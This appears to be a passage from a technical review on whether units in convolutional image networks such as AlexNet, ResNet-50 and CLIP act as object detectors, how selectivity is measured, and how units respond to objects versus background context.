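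The same limitation affects evidence in favour of detectors. Bau, Zhu and colleagues measured their aeroplane unit by balanced accuracy, which is informedness rescaled so that guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect detection scores 100 per cent. Their unit's 85.6 per cent is equivalent to an informedness of 0.71. The butterfly unit's informedness of 0.82 is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent, so the critics' example of a poor detector scores higher than the aeroplane unit, which was presented as a success. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different networks and Gale and colleagues counted only correctly classified pictures. Even so, much of the disagreement is about which errors count, and the units may be quite similar.

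### What people see in synthesised images

Gale and colleagues also tested units with activation maximisation, which doesn't depend on which photographs are in the dataset. It changes an image step by step to raise one unit's activation, and the final image shows something the unit responds to very strongly. If the unit detects lamps, one might expect the final image to show a lamp.

People consistently saw an object in the images for fewer than 5 per cent of the units in conv5 and fc6, compared with 59 per cent of the output units, each of which the designers assigned to a class. The output layer serves as a control because it shows that the method can produce recognisable objects when a unit represents one.

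It also shows that the method often fails, because 41 per cent of the output units didn't pass either. If the images revealed hidden object units as reliably as they reveal output units, a result of 5 per cent would mean about 8 per cent of hidden units encode an object. That is still far below the 45 per cent of conv5 units that people described as objects in Bau and colleagues' study of a scene network. Part of the gap may come from the kind of images people saw. A photograph of a lamp looks like a lamp even if the unit responds only to the curve of its shade, whereas a synthesised image may contain the curve and no lamp.

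### Bus units and missing labels

To check that their results weren't peculiar to AlexNet, Gale and colleagues tested units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors, including bus units. Some of these networks were trained on ImageNet and others on Places. The test for buses used 100,000 images, 300 of them labelled as buses, in line with ImageNet's three bus classes. Gale and colleagues again found low hit rates and many false alarms.

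This test has a weakness, because each picture has only one label. If a unit responds to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light", the test counts a false alarm, although a bus detector should respond to it. Suppose 1 per cent of the 99,700 other pictures contain an unlabelled bus. A flawless bus detector would then have 300 hits and 997 apparent false alarms, a precision of 23 per cent, but its informedness would still be 0.99. Informedness is insensitive to missing labels, which makes the butterfly unit look better than it is but is an advantage here.

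Missing labels are a much less convincing explanation for the butterfly unit's false positives. Tens of thousands of ImageNet photographs of other things are unlikely to have monarch butterflies in the background, although many may share a pattern or colour with them. Missing labels also can't explain the misses, because a picture labelled "school bus" does show a bus, usually as its main subject, and a bus detector ought to respond to it.

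Gale and colleagues also replaced Network Dissection's overlap with a measure of whether a unit's response to an image indicates the image's category. A unit that fires only for bus wheels could have all its active pixels on buses in Network Dissection's test and many false alarms from lorries in Gale and colleagues' test. The aeroplane unit had a low overlap but separated images fairly well. A poor result in Gale and colleagues' test therefore doesn't refute the overlap that Bau and colleagues reported, but it does refute the inference that one could use the unit to tell which pictures contain the object, which is what "detector" suggests to most readers.

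Gale and colleagues grant that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, but their measurements don't depend on how the word is defined. The measurements also don't show whether the network relies on a unit, which ablation would test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a misleading distraction from understanding how networks function.

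### The localist units in recurrent networks

Gale and colleagues report that no unit in AlexNet was even remotely as selective as the "grandmother cell" units that Bowers and colleagues reported in recurrent networks in 2014. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward between steps. Martin describes the 2014 experiment in detail.

The networks had 200 hidden units and learned to recall lists of one, three, five or seven made-up three-letter words. When a network holds several words in memory at once, their activity patterns can blend into one that could stand for a different list. Bowers's group called this risk the superposition catastrophe and proposed that units dedicated to single words or letters avoid it.

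Activations ranged from 0 to 1, and a unit counted as localist if its localist selectivity, measured as a gap between activations, was larger than 0.5. One unit had a gap of 0.9 for the word "gus". With a vocabulary of 30 words, the networks that learned the longest lists had dedicated units for an average of 21 words. With 300 words, more than the number of hidden units, the dedicated units responded to letters instead. Networks trained on single words had no dedicated units, while those trained on lists of three words had an average of six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28.

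These results are less certain than Gale and colleagues' comparison suggests. The researchers tested the trained networks only on single words, so a unit that responded to the letter "n" in the first word might have responded to something else later in a list. With the larger vocabulary, the networks correctly recalled only about 20 per cent of the seven-word lists.

Martin then tried to reproduce the findings and couldn't. No unit in any of the trained networks reached a gap of 0.5, and longer lists did not lead to more selective units. The most selective unit, with a gap of 0.498, was in an untrained network. Untrained networks generally had about as many selective units as trained ones whose initial weights were set the same way, so much of the selectivity may have come from those weights by chance. The replication wasn't exact, because the networks failed to learn the task with settings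 close to the original ones and Martin had to use others. Martin could not explain why the results differed.

The comparison with AlexNet would be unfair even if the 2014 results had replicated. Every "a" in those made-up words was identical, whereas monarch butterflies appear in photographs at different sizes and angles and against different backgrounds. It is much easier for a unit to separate the letter "a" from other letters than to separate 1,241 butterfly pictures from 720,295 others. The failed replication removes much of the reason to expect grandmother cells in other networks, though it doesn't make AlexNet's units any more selective.

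### Do newer measures agree?

An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, criticised precision and CCMAS on similar grounds. In more recent work on faces from outside the group, *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four measures on a VGG-16 network trained both to recognise faces and to categorise objects.

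One measure, the face selectivity index, requires responses to be at least twice as strong for faces as for other things. Another, d-prime, is a signal detection measure that divides the difference between the mean responses to faces and to other things by the spread of the responses. The other two are statistical tests of whether faces produce higher values. When Lado and Dobs examined each position in the activation maps separately, the face selectivity index classed up to 20 per cent of positions as face-selective, while none of the other measures classed more than 3 per cent that way.

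When each map was summarised as a single number, d-prime became the measure that classed the most maps as face-selective, up to 35 per cent. Averaging over a map produced fewer selective units than taking its highest value. A count of "face units" in a convolutional layer thus depends on both the selectivity measure and how the researcher reduces each map to a number.

The measures gave more similar results on a practical test. Lado and Dobs trained simple classifiers to identify 100 people from 96 maps chosen by each measure, and the accuracy was very similar for all four. Measures can therefore differ on which units are most selective and still pick out groups of units with about the same amount of information about faces.

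## Do units follow the categories the network was trained on?

A group of units can carry information about a category even if none of its members is a good detector. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tried to determine how large the group has to be in AlexNet.

### How many units it takes to recognise a category

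Agrawal and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and tested it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller collection in which people have drawn a box around every object from 20 classes. They ran only the contents of each box through the network, which left out most of the background, and kept the highest value in each of the 256 conv5 maps.

For each class, they ranked the units by average precision. Like Gale and colleagues later, they counted every box, not only those that activated a unit most strongly. A unit scores 1 for cats if every cat activates it more strongly than anything else does, as would be true of a grandmother cell for cats. A few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had units that came close to this standard. For most of the 20 classes, even the best units lost much of their precision at modest levels of recall.

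The researchers then trained a linear classifier for each class, which multiplies each of the 256 values by a weight and adds up the results. They ranked the units by the size of their weights and trained new classifiers on only the top unit, the top two, the top three, and so on in larger steps. The table gives the smallest group that reached half, and then 90 per cent, of the average precision that all 256 units achieved together:

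| Class | Units for half of the full score | Units for 90 per cent of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, the median number of units needed was 10 for half of the full score and 40 for 90 per cent. Smaller groups might reach the same scores, because the units with the largest weights aren't always the best combination. The result for people looks better than it is because PASCAL contains far more people than any other object, and even a random ranking gets a higher average precision on a common class than on a rare one.

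Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 highest-ranked units for each class. Most pairs of classes shared few of these units, though related classes shared more. But with 20 classes and only 256 units, the average unit was in the top 50 for about four classes. The researchers concluded that conv5 has a few units like grandmother cells, but that its code is mostly distributed.

Most of the useful information lay in which units were active rather than in how strongly they responded, especially in the last layers. When the researchers replaced every positive value in fc7 with 1, the score on a PASCAL classification test fell only from 74.1 to 73.7 per cent. The same change in conv5 lowered the score from 65.6 to 60.8 per cent.

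### How the training task changes the units

Zhou and colleagues compared the ImageNet and Places versions of AlexNet and found that the early layers of both networks responded most to similar pictures. By fc7, pictures of objects made up 78 per cent of the top 100 pictures for the ImageNet network and 24 per cent for the Places network. This difference was already clear in conv4.

These figures measure a layer's total activation, so a few very active units could account for much of the difference. The object pictures also came from the same collection as the ImageNet network's training pictures. That network may therefore have been responding partly to the look of ImageNet photographs, which often have one large subject in the middle, rather than to the categories themselves.

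Retraining gives more direct evidence, because researchers can follow the same units from one task to another. Agrawal and colleagues continued training their network on PASCAL's 20 classes and measured selectivity by entropy, which is low when the boxes that activate a unit come from only a few classes. For the most selective tenth of units, entropy fell by 6.5 per cent in fc6 and 5.2 per cent in fc7, but by only 1 per cent in conv5. On an object-detection test, the network scored 53.3 per cent when only the fully connected layers were updated and 54.1 per cent when all layers were. With about three times as many labelled boxes, the scores were 56.0 and 59.2 per cent, so updating the convolutional layers helped more.

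The extended version of Network Dissection reports much larger changes in conv5. Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, a set of 1.6 million pictures of scenes. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept the same concept name and 117 changed. Unit 15 went from white dogs to waterfalls, and units 136 and 144 went from dogs to horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as "pasture" and "corral". When they retrained a Places365 network on ImageNet, 135 units kept their names and several others became dog units.

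Most of the 117 changed units still responded to something visually similar:

| What the old and new concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Only 13 units moved to a similar type of object, while 96 kept a similar shape, texture or colour. Unit 15 was briefly named "white" and then "crystalline" before getting its final name, "waterfall", which suggests that retraining adapted a response to white, textured areas. "Dog" was a good name for that response among ImageNet's pictures but not among pictures of scenes. The number of changed names may overstate how much the units changed, because a small change in a unit's scores can change which name ranks first.

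The two retraining experiments used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable. The difference is still plausible. PASCAL's 20 classes are objects much like those in ImageNet, and it has only about 5,000 training pictures, so retraining on it would change the convolutional units less.

Networks can also develop object units without labels. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reports units for faces, cat faces and human bodies in a network trained on unlabelled pictures from YouTube. Zhou and colleagues tested self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks whose answers come from the data rather than from people. These networks had mostly texture units, but the exceptions make sense given the tasks. A network that learned to predict the sounds accompanying a picture had some object units, perhaps because recognising people and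 cars helps to predict sounds. A network that solved jigsaw puzzles had units for people's heads.

Other studies found a similar mixture. In *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016), the researchers named conv5 units by hand and found object units in a network trained on sound, but more (117) in one trained on human labels. A later version, *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017), reports more object units in the sound-trained network than in one trained to track moving patches in videos. *Self-supervised learning of visual features through embedding images into text topic spaces* (2017) describes a network trained to predict the topics of text accompanying pictures. Most of the units it describes respond to textures such as grass and water, and a few respond to objects such as faces. Zhou and colleagues found many object units in a network trained to write captions, which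 often name objects. Object units can therefore develop without labels, but the training task affects how many there are.

### Dogs, animals and vehicles

Some units seem to respond to categories broader than any class the network was trained on. ImageNet has labels for individual dog breeds but none for dogs in general, yet 15 units in an AlexNet trained on it responded to dogs. Agrawal and colleagues found units like grandmother cells for only a few categories, including cats and cars, which ImageNet also splits into several classes with no general class for either.

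Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, looked for such groups systematically in GoogLeNet. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that "bird" comes under "vertebrate" and "vertebrate" under "organism". The researchers averaged each unit's response over the pictures in each class, put the 1,000 classes in WordNet order, and looked for units with high averages throughout one branch. They scored the match between a unit and a group *G* by

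R = Q₁/₄(responses to pictures in *G*) / Q₃/₄(responses to all other pictures),

where Q₁/₄ is the value that three-quarters of the responses exceed and Q₃/₄ is the value that one-quarter exceed. If R is above 1, some threshold has at least 75 per cent of the group above it and at most 25 per cent of the other pictures, which means an informedness of at least 0.5. That is a modest standard. If the group makes up 5 per cent of all pictures, a unit that only just meets it has a precision of about 14 per cent.

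No unit in an early layer singled out wheeled vehicles, but some units in a later layer did. Certain units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, and the researchers concluded that these units detect a pose common to both. Shape and pose could distinguish birds, mammals and insects, while background helped distinguish groups such as fishes. No unit responded much more strongly to devices than to everything else. Devices are grouped by their use and vary greatly in appearance. The units thus seem to follow WordNet's groups only when the members of a group look alike.

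The network's mistakes have the same structure. In over 98 per cent of misclassifications, the wrong class and the correct one belonged to the same large group, either natural objects or artefacts, although standard training treats all wrong answers alike. AlexNet separated these two groups after one pass through the training images, but took much longer to separate individual classes.

Alsallakh and colleagues then added branches to AlexNet that were trained to sort pictures into groups from the hierarchy, starting with three broad groups at the first layer. The network's top-ranked label was wrong for 34.3 per cent of pictures, down from 42.6 per cent. The researchers credited the hierarchy, but the branches also gave early layers a direct training signal, which might have helped even with arbitrary groups.

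A unit can seem to represent several levels of a hierarchy when it represents only one. *HINT* (2022), which describes a method for finding the units that contribute to a concept, reports that unit 445 contributed more than any other to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". But a unit that responded only to dogs could contribute to all five concepts, because every picture of a dog is also a picture of a mammal and an animal, and ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. To show that the unit represents mammals, someone would have to test it on mammals that aren't carnivores, such as cows and rabbits. The same paper reports a unit that contributed to both "bird" and "car", which the hierarchy would not explain.

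### Similar appearance or shared meaning

Kreiman (2019), in *What do neurons really want?*, argues that a neuron's selective response to a category is not evidence that it encodes the category's meaning, because members of a category tend to share visual features. He writes mainly about the brain but makes this argument with convolutional networks.

Kreiman trained a small network to sort pictures into six classes: biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. It classified 78 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. He then showed it human faces and houses, which were not among its classes, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them using only the network's six outputs. This classifier was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

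The sports-car unit separated faces from houses best, followed by the rose unit. The Labrador unit did worse than both, even though Labradors have faces. Removing the few faces and houses that appeared in the training pictures did not change the result. The two outputs of another network, trained only to distinguish desks from fried rice, still separated faces from houses with 73 per cent accuracy.

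The sports-car unit responded more strongly to faces than to houses. Someone who tested only those two categories might have called it a face unit, although it responded much more strongly to sports cars. Even the name "sports-car unit" means only that the unit responds to visual features common in ImageNet's pictures of sports cars. Kreiman generated an image of distorted, dog-like patches that activated AlexNet's Labrador output unit more strongly than any of 1,846 photographs of Labradors.

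The units that Alsallakh and colleagues found most relevant to strawberries support this view for hidden layers. One responded to red objects, another to dotted objects, a third to bumpy objects, and a fourth to triangular natural objects. Pictures of strawberries that were unripe or shown without colour did not activate the first unit, and GoogLeNet often misclassified them. Together the four units identify most strawberries, but each responds to a visual feature that other things also have.

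Kreiman proposes separating the two explanations by using things whose appearance and meaning conflict. For example, a tennis ball looks like a lemon but is related in meaning to a tennis racket. A unit that encodes appearance should respond similarly to the ball and the lemon, while one that encodes meaning should respond similarly to the ball and the racket but differently to the lemon. Each picture would have to show one thing alone, because photographs of rackets often include a ball. A more demanding test would add a tennis court, a tennis skirt and the word "Wimbledon".

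Kreiman also suggests defining semantic encoding as any visual discrimination that this family of networks can't account for. The definition may work for brain research, where the networks serve as a baseline. But it can't be used to test whether the networks themselves encode semantics, because it rules that out from the start.

Verosky and Cheung (2024), in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, ran a test that partly meets Kreiman's requirements. They used grey pictures of animals and objects, half round and half elongated, with matched basic image statistics. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on captions both separated animals from objects with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy. Responses grouped the pictures by shape in earlier layers and by category in the last layers.

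Overall shape therefore can't explain the result, but animals still share features such as eyes, fur and legs. Accuracy fell to between 53 and 80 per cent when the researchers kept only the coarse or only the fine detail in each picture, and even the late layers then grouped the pictures mainly by shape. This would be surprising if the networks represented "animal" independently of appearance. The experiment compared whole layers, so individual units might behave differently.

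### Networks trained on captions

The caption-trained network was a version of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP trains an image network and a text network to produce similar outputs for a picture and its caption, and different outputs for mismatched pairs. The same caption word can accompany a photograph, a drawing or a picture of writing, so a unit that responds to all three may help match pictures to captions.

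Goh, Olah and colleagues found many such units in a large CLIP network based on ResNet-50 (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). One responded to spiders, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book character Spider-Man, both in costume and in drawings. They contrast it with a unit in Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

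The Spider-Man unit meets one of the two conditions in Kreiman's test, because it responds similarly to things that look very different. The other condition would require low responses to things that look like spiders but have nothing to do with them. The unit could respond to all these pictures without representing what a spider is, because their captions share a label and a unit can learn to respond to unrelated appearances that predict the same word. In that sense, the unit follows its training task much as a bus unit might follow the label "school bus".

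Goh and colleagues found most of these units by looking at synthesised images and the pictures that activated the units most strongly, so the units' names need the same caution as the earlier ones. For a few units, they also labelled more than 1,500 pictures to estimate how likely different subjects were at each level of activation.

OpenAI's account of the work gives evidence that one unit affects the network's answers. A finance unit responded to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The researchers found that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they couldn't find a San Francisco unit. They suspected the information lay in a combination of units.

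Lu and Wang (2025), in *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They used 240 pictures, 40 each of faces, bodies, scenes, words, scrambled scenes and scrambled words. What they call a neuron is a single position in one unit's activation map, so their counts are not counts of units. A position was selective for faces if its response to faces was significantly higher than its response to each of the other five categories. In the last convolutional layer, the results were:

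| Preferred category | Selective positions in ResNet-50 | Selective positions in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.20% | 3.78% |
| Bodies | 1.80% | 2.50% |
| Scenes | 0.81% | 5.98% |
| Words | 1.34% | 2.69% |

CLIP had more selective positions than ResNet-50 in every category, but in many layers they were less selective on average. Lu and Wang measured selectivity with an index that has the same form as CCMAS, so it can miss strong responses to one of the other categories. The scene-selective positions were concentrated in a few units in ResNet-50 but spread across many in CLIP.

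Lu and Wang attribute these differences to language, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, and far more of them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions. Lu and Wang also argue that the scrambled pictures rule out explanations based on visual features. Scrambling tests whether basic properties such as texture are enough to explain the responses, but it destroys shapes as well as meaning. A position that responded only to the shapes of letters would still prefer words to scrambled words.

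ResNet-50 had positions selective for words, although ImageNet has no class for written words. A selective response therefore doesn't require a matching class in the training labels, as was also the case for faces and houses in Kreiman's networks.

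## Do units respond to the object or to its surroundings?

The aeroplane unit that Bau and colleagues tested on ImageNet separated aeroplanes from other objects fairly well. But photographs of aeroplanes tend to show sky or a runway too, so we can't tell from the unit's score whether the unit responded to the aeroplane or to its surroundings.

### How much of the picture affects a unit

A convolutional unit's value at one position depends only on the pixels inside a window, called its receptive field. The architecture determines the window's maximum size, because each filter covers a few positions in the layer below, each of which covers a few positions in the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels. For AlexNet's last pooling layer, pool5, the maximum is a square 195 pixels wide. Pixels near the edge of the square reach the unit through fewer connections than pixels near the centre,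 so the area that matters in practice may be much smaller.

Zhou and colleagues measured that area by covering up small parts of pictures. For each unit, they took the pictures that activated it most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each. Each copy had an 11-pixel-wide patch of random pixels in a different place, on a grid with three-pixel spacing. They ran the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed, which gave a map of the spots that affected it. They then centred each picture's map on the position where the unit had fired most strongly and averaged the maps.

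| Layer | Width in theory (pixels) | Measured width, Places network | Measured width, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

A square 72 pixels wide covers about 10 per cent of a 224-pixel picture, whereas the theoretical square covers 76 per cent. How much context fits into the smaller square depends on the size of the object. If a bus nearly fills the picture, the smaller square can lie entirely inside the bus. If the bus measures only 30 by 30 pixels, it takes up 17 per cent of the square, and the street fills the rest.

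The method may also underestimate the effect of context. If a unit responds to the texture of tarmac, covering 11 pixels of road changes little because the rest of the road is still visible. The position of the context relative to the object also varies between pictures, so averaging the maps blurs it.

The limit applies only to single positions in a map. Each unit in fc6 adds up values from all 36 positions of every pool5 map, so any part of the picture can affect it. Many later networks replace AlexNet's fully connected layers with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its mean. In ResNet-50 this mean covers 49 positions, so if a unit fires at both a bus and the road beside it, its final value combines the two. Even before pooling, the theoretical window in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer is wider than the picture. The small windows in AlexNet's conv5 therefore can't be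 used to judge how much context affects the late units of newer networks.

### Units that follow the background

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a unit in the fifth layer of a network much like AlexNet for which the nine image patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common. To see what had activated it, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, back to the pixels. The resulting patterns showed the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) illustrates four units, including one in a middle layer of GoogLeNet that also responded mostly to the background. Another of the four responded mostly to the eyes of animals.

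Such examples show that background units exist, but not how common they are. They also don't show whether a unit that now responds to an object at first responded to the object's surroundings.

Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that a unit can respond to an object's surroundings before it responds to the object. In the extended version of Network Dissection, they tracked six conv5 units while AlexNet learned to classify scenes. Unit 74 matched "road" before it matched "car", and unit 108 matched "road" before it matched "airplane". A partly trained network may already be able to detect roads because they are large, plain surfaces, and runways look much like roads. Further training could then have strengthened the response to the vehicles on them.

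As with the retrained units, however, unit 74 may have changed less than its new name suggests. It might still have responded to roads after "car" overtook "road" in the ranking. Testing the trained unit on empty roads and on cars in showrooms would show whether it responds to roads, cars or both. Six units are also too few to establish a general pattern, and at least one of the others, unit 138, matched snowy mountains after 2,446 training steps, about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the pictures. The researchers found no sign that conv5 units generally match textures or materials before they match objects.

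### Sorting late units into object and background

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people to judge whether units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 responded to the object or to something else. This layer has 2,048 units, each with one value per picture. Singla and Feizi used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people can more easily recognise what activates the units of such "robust" networks.

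For each class, they ranked the units by importance, which they defined as

importance of unit *j* for class *i* = (mean value of *j* over pictures that the network assigns to *i*) × (weight from *j* to the output for *i*),

and kept the top five. They then showed workers on Mechanical Turk the five pictures from the class that activated each unit most strongly, along with heatmaps of the areas responsible. The workers also saw versions of the pictures that the researchers had altered to raise the unit's value. These helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture exaggerated the wires.

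Five workers judged whether each unit's feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi called the unit "core" for the class if most workers chose the main object, and "spurious" if most chose a separate object or the background.

The first study covered 232 classes and five units for each, making 1,160 class-unit pairs. Workers judged 160 pairs (14 per cent) spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious pair. All five units were judged spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* and found 630 spurious pairs among 5,000 (12.6 per cent), across 357 classes.

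By this measure, seven out of eight of the most important pairs involve the object itself. But "core" covers any part or property of the object, such as fur or a beak, so a core unit isn't necessarily an object detector. The share of spurious pairs might also rise if workers judged more units per class, since the first study found more of them at ranks four and five than at higher ranks. On the other hand, Singla and colleagues found that training a ResNet to be robust also makes it more sensitive to spurious features, so an ordinary ResNet-50 might have fewer spurious pairs.

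Each label also describes a unit's relation to a particular class, so the same unit can be spurious for one class and core for another. One unit in the extended study appears to respond to mountains. It is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", which are often photographed in front of mountains, but core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano".

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for context in combinations of units rather than in single units. For each training picture of a class, they multiplied every late unit's value by its weight for that class to get the unit's contribution to the class score. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of contributions that varied most from picture to picture. Two people checked the ten most promising combinations for every class and identified 322 spurious ones, in 233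 classes.

In the class "hummingbird", one of these combinations responds to red plastic bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15 per cent of the class's training pictures, and part of one in another 15 per cent. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the five most important units for "hummingbird" in the robust network from the earlier studies all picked out similar pictures, and none revealed the feeder. A network can therefore use context that doesn't show up in any of the single units people check.

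### Hiding the object, changing the background

It is hard to tell whether a unit responds to an object or to its usual background from pictures that contain both. A more direct approach is to change one and keep the other, by covering the object, covering the background, or pasting the object into another scene. A unit that responds to the object should lose its response in the first case and keep it in the other two. A unit that responds to the background should do the reverse.

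Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, put the ideal into an equation. Let *X* be a picture and *m* a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else. Let φ(*X*) be the activation maps for the picture, and *p*(*m*) the mask reduced to the size of those maps. The representation treats the object independently of its surroundings if

φ(*m* · *X*) = *p*(*m*) · φ(*X*).

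The left side gives the activations when everything except the object is blank. The right side gives the activations for the whole picture, cropped to the object. The two sides differ if the surroundings change the activations at the object's position. Stone and colleagues apply this condition only to masks of whole objects, because a network that met it for every possible mask would have to treat each pixel separately and would not be useful.

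In an ordinary VGG network, placing a cup near an aeroplane greatly changed the activations in the aeroplane's region. The comparison combined all the units in the layer, so the change could have come from a few units or from most of them.

#### Tests on single units

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and, at each position, recorded the total activation of one fifth-layer unit and the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class. They chose the unit that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture.

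In a picture of a Pomeranian, hiding the dog's face with the square lowered both the unit's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest unit in the layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the answer depended most on a wheel. In a third picture, the strongest unit responded to faces, but the answer depended on a dog, so the unit was responding to context. Three pictures are too few to show how often the unit and the answer depend on different parts of a picture, but they do show that testing the network's answer can't replace testing the unit.

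Covering part of an object also has side effects, so the fall in a unit's activation is a poor measure of how much of its response came from the covered part. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) describes an experiment that placed black blocks over simple shapes and recorded units in AlexNet and VGG-16. When half of each shape was covered, VGG-16 units gave uniformly low responses to all the shapes, even though the other half was still visible. Neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that responds to complex shapes also responded less, but they kept their preferences.

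#### Tests on the network's answer

Most experiments with altered pictures measure only the network's final output. Several of them test object detectors, which in computer vision are whole networks that draw a box around each object and name it, rather than single units.

*Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) reports tests of two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, on images with either the object or the background hidden. With the background hidden, Faster R-CNN's performance fell by 61 per cent for bottles but rose by 2 per cent for sinks. With the object hidden, both networks lost more than 70 per cent of their performance for classes such as dogs and fire hydrants. YOLO's performance for television monitors, however, rose by 3.5 per cent, perhaps partly because a blank area on a desk resembles a screen.

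Other studies edited the scenes instead. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) removed objects that usually accompany the target and filled the gaps with plausible background, which significantly changed the outputs of classifiers and of networks that label every pixel. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) pasted objects into unusual places, which sometimes changed how a network labelled other objects far away in the image. Pasting also leaves abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs, so some of these effects may come from the editing rather than the missing context.

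Deeper networks seem to depend less on the background. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* compared how well people and networks recognized objects shown against a fitting background, an unfitting one or none. Both did better with a fitting background than with an unfitting one. People did best with no background, while networks did at least as well with a fitting background as with none. The background influenced the answers of shallow networks fairly strongly and those of deeper ones hardly at all.

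Many units in a deep network can respond to the background even if the final layers give those responses little weight. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) blocked activations inside a network at positions on either the object or the background. Blocking those on the object affected the decision far more, although the network's layers passed on both kinds of activation to a similar extent.

Singla and Feizi found classes for which accuracy depends on the background. They used the heatmaps of their core and spurious units to choose where to add noise to pictures, then ran the pictures through an ordinary ResNet-50. For "drake", a male duck, accuracy was 95.4 per cent without noise. Noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 per cent, but noise on spurious features, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 per cent.

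Neuhaus and colleagues collected unedited photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object, 75 for each of 100 features, and tested whether networks classified them as the object anyway. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a network gives a higher class probability to a genuine picture of the class than to a picture showing only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

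| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | First ImageNet's larger set of about 21,000 classes, then the 1,000 | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | First the larger set, then the 1,000 | 86.0% | 0.917 |

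The larger set has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, which may be why training on it helped. But the training didn't remove the problem, and networks trained on still larger collections from the web did no better. The scores don't measure how often a bird feeder misleads a network in everyday use, because every test photograph had already misled at least two of four networks. The table also covers only networks from 2022 or earlier.

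The ranking of architectures depends on the test. ViT-B, a transformer, did better here than the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. But in Singla and colleagues' noise tests on 42 networks, transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks were.

### Is a response to context a mistake?

Calling such features "spurious" implies that a network should ignore them, and the hummingbird feeder is a good example of why it should. In ImageNet's training pictures, these feeders appear only with hummingbirds, so a network can use a feeder to identify the bird without making more errors in training or on test pictures from the same collection. But the four networks that Neuhaus and colleagues examined also classified photographs of feeders with no bird as "hummingbird", and even photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is a class they had learned.

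The opposing view is that context is evidence of what an object is, since ducks, for example, tend to be on water. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* describes networks trained on pictures in which the link between object and background varied from none to complete. Accuracy was 0.85 when the link was complete and below 0.72 in every other condition. Context can also be the only evidence available. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match, whose flame may be so bright that it hides the matchstick.

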